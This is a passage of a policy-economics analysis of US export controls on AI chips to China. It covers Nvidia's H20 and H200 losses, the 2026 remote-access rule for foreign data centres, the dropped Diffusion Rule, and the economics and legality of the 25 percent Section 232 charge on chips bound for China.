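These results are compatible, because a company that loses Chinese customers can have lower revenue than it otherwise would and still spend more on research each year. If a company had planned to double its research budget and controls reduced the increase to 70 percent, CSIS would record strong growth even though the controls had kept research spending well below its planned level. ITIF's result concerns a much larger loss than any so far, and it could be right about a full ban even if narrow controls did no harm.

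The studies conflict on one point, whether research budgets move in step with revenue. At Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was 69 percent higher than a year earlier, but research spending was only 47 percent higher. If budgets also fall more slowly than sales, ITIF's model exaggerates the damage to research. But one fast-growing company is weak evidence for how others would behave when sales shrink.

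### Nvidia and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of its leading chips, mainly for China, to comply with earlier export rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there. Nvidia then took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips in stock and supplies it had agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. For the next quarter it expected to lose about $8.0 billion in sales, or about 15 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have had.

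That one quarter's loss is about the same as the $7.7 billion that ITIF estimated all American chip companies would lose in a year from a limited set of listings. ITIF used 2024 sales and assumed a 10 percent loss of the Chinese market, and demand for AI chips was growing much faster than that market as a whole.

The $4.5 billion charge and the lost sales overlap, so adding them would overstate the loss. The charge covers money that Nvidia had spent or promised to spend, and the lost sales would have recovered that money plus a profit.

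Nvidia found few buyers outside China for the H20, because customers who could buy its best chips had little reason to want a deliberately weakened version. In August 2025 Nvidia reported quarterly H20 sales of about $650 million to a customer outside China and none to customers in China. The sale let it reverse $180 million of its earlier provisions for unsold stock, or 4 percent of the $4.5 billion charge.

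When Nvidia has not yet made the chips it would have sold to China, it loses those sales but can still use the factory capacity. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, can use the same capacity for different products. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200 chips for China and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, its newest hardware. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

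Nvidia's revenue has grown rapidly since then. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, twice as much as a year before. The company expected about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

Nvidia might have earned even more than these figures with China as a customer, so the controls may still have cost it money. How much depends on whether it had spare chips to sell. Nvidia announced in November 2025 that its chips for cloud companies were sold out. If other buyers are already waiting at the current price, a chip that cannot go to China goes to the next of them, and the seller loses almost nothing.

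A ban costs the seller more if Chinese demand would have raised the price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia can make one million chips and that, with China in the market, it sells 200,000 there and 800,000 elsewhere for $30,000 each. After a ban, it has to lower the price to $28,000 to sell all one million elsewhere. The ban blocks orders worth $6 billion, but revenue falls by only $2 billion. Of that $2 billion, $1.6 billion is saved by the customers who would have bought the 800,000 chips anyway.

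In this situation, an export ban moves money from chip makers to domestic AI developers and cloud companies. The market-research firm TechInsights described the reverse effect in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), after the US government decided to allow H200 sales. It expected Chinese buyers to compete directly with existing customers, which could let Nvidia raise its prices. American cloud companies therefore have a financial reason to support controls that Nvidia opposes.

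The shortage protects Nvidia only while it lasts. By October 2026 the company had agreed to spend $390 billion on supplies and manufacturing capacity, more than triple the amount six months earlier. If demand weakened and a new restriction then closed another large market, Nvidia could face the H20 problem again on a much larger scale.

US rules are only part of the reason for Nvidia's losses in China. Officials allowed small shipments of H200s in early 2026, but Asia Times attributed the reported halt in production partly to Beijing's policy of supporting Chinese chips. China had already banned the American memory maker Micron's products from critical infrastructure in 2023. American companies would probably have lost some of these sales even without US controls, although the controls gave Beijing another reason to favour its own suppliers.

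### Cold War computers and commercial satellites

It is also hard to tell what restrictions caused in older cases. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on exports of strategic technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Computers were among the main controlled products. American rules were often stricter than the allies' rules and could also apply when a customer in Western Europe wanted to resell an American product.

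The best-known estimate of the cost of export controls comes from *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology. It put the direct cost to the American economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion, about 0.2 percent of the country's output, and the number of lost jobs at 188,000. Most of the lost sales were to other Western countries rather than to the Soviet bloc. Buying American meant delays and legal obligations, so some Western customers preferred suppliers elsewhere.

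The $9.3 billion combines lost sales with administrative costs and reduced research, so it is not a pure resource cost. The job figure is an estimate of the jobs the lost exports would have supported, not of how many people stayed unemployed. The pattern of the losses is more useful than the total. American companies lost business with U.S. allies because of a rule aimed at other countries. Similarly, the New York Fed study later found that suppliers also lost Chinese customers who were not on any list.

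Commercial satellites are the standard example of a restriction that helped foreign competitors. In the 1990s, investigators examined whether American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets while studying failed launches. In response, Congress moved communications satellites to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons, effective March 1999. Exporters then needed State Department approval under strict arms-sales rules, even for many ordinary parts. Most commercial satellites returned to the more flexible dual-use rules in 2014.

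The rules gave European manufacturers a selling point. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian company, offered satellites without controlled American parts, which customers could launch cheaply on Chinese rockets. American component makers lost European customers through no fault of their own. American investigators later found that some of the supposedly unrestricted satellites did contain controlled American parts.

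By common industry counts, the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from about two-thirds in the late 1990s to well under half by the mid-2000s. Manufacturers blamed the munitions rules for much of the decline. But a collapse in telecommunications investment after 2000 reduced orders, and European manufacturers were becoming more competitive anyway. Customers order only a few dozen large satellites in a typical year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares considerably. American companies clearly lost some sales because of the rules, but the fall in market share is too crude a measure to show how many.

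### When foreign competitors take the sale

Chips are harder to replace than satellites, but buyers have found partial substitutes. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the control lists took on new Chinese suppliers, though their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold chip-making machines to large Chinese companies for years before its own government restricted the exports.

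*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, found the same pattern in monthly trade data. US controls reduced American chip exports to China, while exports of chip-making equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Chinese companies were apparently buying machines to make some of the chips they could no longer import.

An earlier American rule, from 2007, had a different result. It restricted exports to China of dual-use products with military applications. Officials first proposed controls on 77 product categories, then removed 18. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese importers of the 59 remaining categories with importers of the 18 removed. The value of the affected companies' purchases of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of its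 earlier average. The value of their purchases of these goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss.

Foreign competition may be stronger for other products. One of the officials' criteria for dropping a product was that China could easily buy it elsewhere, so the 59 categories were probably harder to replace than most. Chinese companies that had supplied these goods to the affected importers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled products. American sellers may therefore have lost little to other exporters at first, but faced stronger Chinese rivals later.

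Something similar may be happening in AI chips. In August 2025 Nvidia warned in a stock filing that it might be shut out of China's data-centre market unless it developed a competitive product that the US government would approve. Fortune (2025) reported that around that time shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 15.7 percent in a day, and those of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose 10.4 percent. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently expected Chinese companies to gain market share.

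Supporters of controls see foreign substitution as a reason to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. A contribution to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, replying to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The greatest danger, on its account, is that a foreign company fills the gap while China catches up. Allied controls would protect American sellers from losing customers to Dutch or Japanese companies, but those companies would then lose sales too, and the controls would not stop Chinese suppliers from growing.

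Sellers have mostly borne these losses themselves. Nvidia's shareholders absorbed the H20 charge, and no general scheme repaid satellite makers for lost orders. Some researchers think compensating companies would be good policy, whether or not they have a legal right to it. A proposal in Lawfare would combine stricter controls with tax credits for affected industries, to support research and give companies less reason to lobby against the rules.

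The difficulty is deciding how much to pay. Nvidia could point to $8 billion of lost H20 sales in one quarter, but a fair payment would subtract the cost of making the chips, the profit on whatever it sold instead, and the sales Beijing would have blocked anyway. A credit based on lost revenue would pay the most to companies with large Chinese sales, even if they had other customers waiting, although a small supplier that lost its largest customer and found no replacement would need the money more.

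## What restricted buyers and foreign data centres pay

Export controls are intended to burden buyers, with lost sales as a side effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its November 2026 rule to weaken Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, so the rule would have failed if those companies could still train as quickly and cheaply as before.

Only some of the buyer's losses serve the rule's purpose. A Chinese developer that has to train a weaker model loses the ability the rule targets. If it can pay a smuggler extra and train the same model, it loses only money. The rule also harms people it does not target, such as the owner of a Malaysian data centre or a programmer in Europe who uses a Chinese model.

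### A Chinese developer's options

A developer that cannot buy the best American chips can use Chinese ones, rent American chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or train less. Most large developers combine several of these, and the evidence on what each costs is patchy.

Chinese chips use more power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of a large cluster. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that chips from Huawei and Cambricon needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to generate the same amount of text. A cluster of 100,000 chips that draws 150 megawatts would use about $105 million of electricity a year at an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the cluster cost $4 billion and lasts five years, the hardware costs $800 million a year. Using 40 percent more power would add about 5 percent to the combined annual cost of hardware and electricity.

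The larger problem is getting enough Chinese chips and keeping them running through months of training. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. Developers also have to rewrite software. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its code from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's, which takes up the time of engineers who could otherwise improve its models.

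Smuggled chips have a clearer price. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Racks of eight B200s, then among Nvidia's best chips, sold for up to about $489,000, roughly 50 percent above the American price, or about $20,000 more per chip. Part of that premium pays for work such as setting up shell companies and moving goods through several countries, and part is a scarcity rent for the middlemen. The figure comes from one period and from sellers in an illegal market, so it is a poor guide to prices in late 2026. It suggests that the controls made these chips more expensive in China but that buyers could still get them.

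Chinese companies avoided most of this expense by renting abroad, where they could apparently still use the chips they could not buy. According to The National Law Review (2026), demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where new data centres served Chinese customers. Renting abroad caused some inconvenience. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a Chinese company whose engineers reportedly carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to develop models there.

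### Later models

The November rule restricts this rental business, and Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who says its major releases usually come six months apart. The company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which the source says capacity in China could not replace. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027.

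The effect of a longer gap between releases depends on how much each model improves on the last. If every release is still as good as Moonshot could have made it by that date, going from a release every six months to one a year raises the average age of its newest model from three months to six, leaving users about three months worse off. But if the company needs twice as long to make the same step forward, it makes half as much progress each year and falls further behind for as long as the shortage lasts. The second case seems closer to what a shortage of training compute would do, although better algorithms could make up some of the loss.

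The forecast comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cut-off. Moonshot is already looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors. European compute may not help much, because the rule applies to data centres there too.

Other delays have more than one cause. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), a source told reporters. The new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on remote access would mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall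 behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from three to six months to about nine, but that estimate does not separate the effect of chip controls from the role of distillation.

Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. If so, scarce compute may hold developers back less than one would expect from the number of chips they lack.

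Any delay would also hurt customers outside China, because many Chinese models are open. An American start-up that relies on Kimi would have to wait longer for the next version or pay more for a closed model.

### What the Chinese state absorbs

Chinese governments have started paying part of the developers' costs. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that subsidies in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres with Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify.

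At the full discount, the subsidy more than covers the extra power. A chip that uses 40 percent more electricity than an H20, but pays half as much per unit, has a power bill 30 percent lower than an H20 at the full electricity price. The country still has to generate the additional electricity, and local governments or power companies pay for it. The rest of the discount is a transfer to the owners of data centres. Part of the expense also came from Beijing's own policy of favouring Chinese chips.

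Cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for rented computing power. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, or about $84 million. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 4,800 H100s for a year, enough for roughly 60 percent of one training run of 10^26 operations. The vouchers are more useful to small companies than to frontier developers.

A voucher is a charge in reverse, so buyers and sellers split the benefit as they would split a charge. With the invented short-run elasticities used earlier, data-centre owners would get 83 percent of a nationwide subsidy through higher rents. A single city's vouchers should help its developers more, because they can rent from data centres elsewhere in China. But subsidies cannot quickly increase the country's supply of chips, so a voucher that helps one developer get compute may leave less for another.

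### The remote access rule

BIS defines the rule's threshold in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. TPP is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can carry out about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

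A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies already covered by the chip controls, mainly Chinese ones, access to an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit.

This limit allows small projects but not frontier training. A group of 757 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. Developers cannot easily avoid the limit by using several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. Sites without such links would be little use for a single large run. The text does not cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States, since those chips have never left the country.

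The rule also covers indirect access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies, for example, to a customer in Singapore that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. Compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS.

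Data centres that already provided large amounts of compute to covered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December sets the deadline at 17 February 2027. The cost to Moonshot and other Chinese customers depends heavily on how many licences officials grant, which they will decide case by case.

Some data centres may also have to pay penalties for past business. BIS now says that a 2023 control already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A court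 might therefore reject part of the new rule, but data centres must decide long before any judgment whether to keep their Chinese customers.

### Duties on sellers, data centres and other customers

The main duties fall on companies that sell or house chips, and these companies can pass some of the work on to their customers.

| Party | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Sellers of chips and servers | Apply for licences, obtain evidence of the data centre's customer checks, and warn buyers that a later change of use may need permission |
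| Owners of foreign data centres | Find out who owns or controls each customer, add up the compute that covered companies use, and obtain a licence before serving them above the limit |
| Customers who are not the target | Disclose their owners and what they use the compute for, when the data centre asks |
| Lenders | Check whether a borrower's income depends on customers it may lose |

The duties in the last two rows come mostly from contracts and ordinary caution rather than directly from the rule. Katten advises data centres to ask customers how they will use the compute, forbid resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and end their contracts. A German company with no connection to China could therefore have more paperwork and less privacy.

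Sellers have a strong reason to insist on these checks. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data centre that protects its customers' identities may therefore be unable to buy chips. Small data centres could suffer most, because checking who owns a customer that rents eight chips may take as long as checking who owns one that rents 8,000.

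Official estimates of paperwork capture little of this. When BIS issued its first major AI chip rule in October 2022, it estimated that a licence application would take an applicant about half an hour. That covers filling in the form, but tracing a customer's owners through several countries could take days.

### The cost to other countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of smuggling from these countries unusually high. It judges applications case by case and looks at how well each government controls exports and works with American officials.

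Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement, provided the seller reports each sale every month. The reports must list the parties, the product, the quantity and the TPP, among other things, according to a separate article in The National Law Review (2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. Some of the Malaysian company's business will probably move to the American one, which is a transfer from Malaysia to the United States. American companies still need a licence if they serve Chinese customers above the 12 million limit.

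The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms than the five countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies. Other sales need a licence, but applications get a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Buyers there face some paperwork and delay but less risk of refusal.

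Data centres that built their business around Chinese customers have the most to lose. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the new rules have left Asia with excess computing capacity. In the short run, its owners have to accept lower rents or leave chips idle.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre rents out 10,000 chips at $2.00 an hour and a Chinese developer uses 6,000 of them. When every chip is rented, the data centre earns $14.6 million a month. If the developer leaves and the rent has to fall to $1.50 to fill every chip, revenue drops by a quarter, to about $11 million. The customers who rented the other 4,000 chips save about $1.5 million a month, so part of what the owner loses goes to them. If nobody rents the 6,000 chips, revenue falls by 60 percent, to $5.8 million, and society also loses the work that the chips could have done.

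A data centre that borrowed heavily might survive the first case but not the second. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that the rule can reduce both a borrower's income and the value of its chips as collateral. In Malaysia, for example, a lender that took over a failed data centre's chips might need an American licence to sell them to another local company.

The restrictions also burden foreign governments. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permits for the export and transit of powerful American AI chips, partly to avoid a reputation as a smuggling route. Malaysian officials therefore now help enforce American policy. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip licensing, which could hurt exporters outside the AI industry.

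The rule can affect chip designers even if they never rent out compute, because it tightens the conditions under which factories may make advanced chips for designers in certain countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved.

### Comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last days of the Biden administration, would have spread the cost over many more countries. It divided the world into three tiers. The first tier included the United States and a small group of close allies. The third included Macau and countries under an arms embargo, such as China. All other countries were in the second tier, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland.

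Each country in the second tier received a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 advanced chips, and a country could double its quota through an agreement with the US government. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer a year, or about 1,700 chips, needed no licence.

A quota can raise prices for customers who have no connection to China. If Polish companies had wanted 80,000 chips but had been able to get only 50,000, compute in Poland would have become more expensive, and the owners of the permitted chips would have earned a scarcity rent. Poland could have asked for a larger quota, but the US government might have wanted something in return.

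Under the November rule, a Polish data centre without Chinese customers can buy as many chips as it can afford once it has completed the customer checks. A data centre that serves Chinese companies faces a limit less than half the old allowance for small orders. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the old allowance counted chips shipped to any ordinary customer, while the new limit counts only compute that restricted companies can use.

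Industry and allied governments protested against the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, so the costs of its quotas remained hypothetical. The new rule places its heaviest costs on five countries, a smaller group with less power to object together, but the Commerce Secretary can add others at any time.

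## The 25 percent charge on AI chips sold to China

Most export controls raise no money, but since January 2026 the US government has charged 25 percent on certain AI chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. The charge gives the treasury part of what Nvidia and its customers gain from sales that officials would once have refused.

The charge began as an informal demand. In August 2025 the US government granted licences for some sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Officials said they expected 15 percent or more of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring it. Fortune reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if political obstacles eased. At 15 percent, the treasury would have received $750 million. But Beijing discouraged companies from buying,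 and Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licences, which would put the 15 percent share at $9 million.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the United States received 25 percent, and he promised AMD and Intel the same approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis written for Congress, points out that Trump did not specify in the announcement what the 25 percent was a share of. The government settled this in January with an import tariff on the chips' value and a new licence rule.

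### From Taiwan to China through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia has to ship it to the United States first to have much chance of a licence to export it to China. The case-by-case review introduced in January covers only exports from the United States, and officials still refuse licences by default for shipments from anywhere else.

The 25 percent charge is a tariff, due when a chip enters the United States. President Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president act against imports that threaten national security. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that importers must declare whether a chip falls within one of two narrow performance ranges, which cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and whether it qualifies for an exemption. The exemptions are for uses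 inside the United States, so chips bound for China do not qualify.

An independent American laboratory then checks that the chip is no more powerful than the licence application states. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch, which lowers the cost of testing, but the whole batch has to enter the United States, so duty is still due on every chip. Nvidia can then export the chip, though Chinese customs may still refuse it.

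Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the tariff does not allow it. Companies can also normally avoid duty by bringing goods into a foreign-trade zone, which counts as outside US customs territory, and then sending them abroad. The licence rule appears to prevent this by requiring testing inside the customs territory.

The tariff and the new licence policy do not cover exactly the same chips. An H100 calculates as fast as an H200, but its slower memory puts it outside the ranges the tariff covers. Nvidia could therefore apply to sell H100s to China under the licence policy without owing the 25 percent charge.

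### How the licence rule protects American buyers

Letting Chinese companies compete for chips could mean higher prices or longer waits for American ones. The text of the rule in the Federal Register (2026) therefore requires an exporter to show that:

- the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, for any of the exporter's advanced chips, beyond normal lead times
- factories will not divert capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
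- the quantity of the product sent to China and Macau, measured by total processing performance, is no more than 50 percent of what American customers have received.

These conditions put Chinese buyers behind American buyers, but they also affect buyers elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia can supply 100,000 H200s. American customers order 60,000, Chinese customers 40,000 and European customers 20,000. The Americans get their full order, and the cap limits the Chinese to 30,000. The rule allows Nvidia to fill the whole Chinese allowance and leave the Europeans with 10,000, half of what they ordered.

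The protection also covers delayed deliveries but not higher prices. If Chinese demand lets Nvidia charge everyone more, the protection doesn't help an American start-up that can no longer afford to order the chips. The cap limits Chinese purchases relative to American purchases of the same product, so it hardly grows once American customers move on to newer chips.

American users are mostly exempt from the tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the exemption for US data centres applies only to facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load. Smaller ones would need another exemption, such as those for start-ups or research. The same analysis describes a bill, the GAIN AI Act, that would go further than the licence rule by giving American businesses first priority on advanced chips.

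### Sales and revenue up to December 2026

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government was less willing to allow the sales because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Nvidia made its first H200 sales to China in the quarter to July 2026. They made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%* (聯合新聞網). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion, so the sales must have been below $1 billion. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-family chips to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the family includes more than the H200.

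Sales in the two quarters totaled less than $3.4 billion, so a 25 percent charge on all of them would have raised at most about $840 million. The actual revenue was probably lower, since some Hopper chips may fall outside the tariff and the value declared to customs may be below the final price. At an assumed $30,000 each, the sales amount to no more than about 110,000 chips. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000.

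AsiaOne also reports that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips should have gone through the United States first. If they did, the 25 percent duty, at a price of $30,000 a chip, would come to $4.5 billion, several times the estimate based on sales. But the 50 percent cap would allow 600,000 chips only if American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s, and the stock would be worth more than five times the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in those two quarters. The reported stock therefore needs more support before the duty on it is counted as revenue.

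On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had left the week before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. As of early December the charge still exists, but Nvidia, which was its main source of revenue, has stopped shipping the chips subject to it.

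### Who bears the charge

Nvidia can afford to pay the charge itself. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,600 to supply, and the duty is $7,500 if customs values the chip at $30,000. The table compares two hypothetical pass-through rates.

| Per chip | No charge | 20 percent passed on | 80 percent passed on |
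|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyer pays | $30,000 | $31,500 | $36,000 |
| Treasury receives | $0 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $22,400 | $16,400 | $20,900 |

For an order of 10,000 chips, the treasury receives $75 million in both cases. The buyer bears $15 million of that at the lower rate and $60 million at the higher one, and Nvidia bears the rest.

The actual rate depends mainly on what else Nvidia could do with the chips. If another customer would pay $30,000 for the same H200, Nvidia has no reason to accept less than that after duty, so the Chinese buyer has to pay $37,500 or go without. The same is true before production, when TSMC could use the capacity for a newer chip that earns Nvidia at least as much.

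Once Nvidia has more H200s than it can sell elsewhere, the buyer is in a stronger bargaining position. This seems to have happened in 2026. 聯合新聞網 reports that Nvidia took $400 million in charges over six months because H200 demand had fallen and it had too much stock. Beijing's import limits may also make it harder for Nvidia to pass the 25 percent charge on to buyers, because it may already charge as much as they will pay for the few chips that can enter China.

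Chinese companies might still have accepted a higher price. In 2025, smugglers were charging them about 50 percent above the American price for newer chips, twice the increase that the full tariff would cause. Without published H200 prices in China, we cannot be certain who bore the tariff, but surplus stock and import limits suggest that Nvidia bore more of it than its customers did. Nvidia has warned investors that it may not be able to pass on all or any of the tariff.

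The timing of the duty adds to Nvidia's risk. An importer owes the duty before the chip reaches China and cannot reclaim it. If Beijing then refuses the chip entry, no Chinese customer will share the cost.

The analysis so far compares the charge with untaxed sales. Compared with the earlier refusals, both Nvidia and the buyer gain from any sale they agree to, and the charge only reduces the gain.

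### Whether the charge is legal

Section 232 allows the president to "adjust the imports" of a product, and critics doubt that this tariff is meant to do that. The tariff exempts most or all chips for American use, and the rest enter the country only because the licence rule requires it. The Commerce Department's investigation found that the United States produces too few chips, which has little to do with chips bound for China. The Congressional Research Service adds that news of the original deal came four months before the investigation's report.

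Defenders of the charge can cite a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that Section 232 permits charges on imports as well as other limits. In February 2026 the Court ruled that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorise tariffs, and it contrasted that law with Section 232, which does. A chip maker could also avoid the tariff by manufacturing in the United States, so the tariff arguably encourages domestic production. Courts have traditionally given presidents some leeway under tariff laws, although a 2024 ruling may have reduced it.

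The ban on licence fees in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is harder to avoid. It forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. Critics argue that these words cover a charge under another law if its purpose is to make exporters pay for a licence. The government issued the tariff and the licence rule within days of each other, and both focus on the same chips. The defence is that the two overlap only partly. The tariff might reach some chips for American use, and it would miss any that Nvidia made in the United States and sold to China. Mayer Brown notes that it also applies to chips that companies import before selling them to foreign customers outside China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, so the outcome is hard to predict.

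The constitutional objection rests on the Export Clause, which forbids the federal government to tax goods that leave any state for export. The Supreme Court has read the clause broadly, striking down taxes on export shipping documents and on marine insurance for export shipments, though it allowed a general tax on company income even for a firm that mainly exported. Defenders say the 25 percent is an import duty, since customs collects it when the chip arrives. Critics reply that the chip enters the United States only to be re-exported. The duty also covers chips for other foreign customers, which helps the government on the licence-fee ban but weakens its case under the Export Clause by suggesting that the duty is charged because the chips are going abroad.

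The Court also permits user fees, which pay for a service the government provides to exporters. Such a fee should roughly match the exporter's use of the service. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value does not match that use, and exporters already pay the testing laboratory separately.

The critics seem to have the stronger case if judges look at the scheme's purpose, while the government seems to have it if they look at where and when the money is collected. The Export Clause matters most in the long run because Congress could amend either statute to allow the charge but cannot authorise a tax on exports.

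A court may never rule on the charge. Courts normally hear a case only from someone the charge harms, and the most obvious plaintiff is Nvidia. But if Nvidia won, the government could refuse the licences. In the example with 20 percent passed on, the charge costs Nvidia $6,000 a chip, while losing the sale would cost it up to $16,400. Chinese buyers have a similar reason not to sue, and most American customers do not pay the duty.

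Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that the law forbids such payments. They asked for access to company records rather than an end to the arrangement. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping could make it more willing to ask for its money back, since it has less to lose if it no longer wants the licences.

### Revenue as a reason to permit sales

The treasury earns the same $7,500 whether a chip goes to a shopping website or to a laboratory that works for the Chinese army. Critics of the charge fear that officials will start to treat this money as a reason to approve sales they should refuse. According to Mayer Brown, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that private Chinese companies buy American chips for uses that will ultimately help hostile armed forces. If he is right, a payment to the treasury does not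 reduce that danger.

The best argument for the charge is that a sale imposes a security risk on the public, and the people who profit from the sale should pay for that risk. Economists recommend such charges for pollution. If the charge equals the expected harm, buyers and sellers will give up any sale worth less to them than that harm, and the public will get some compensation for the sales that go ahead.

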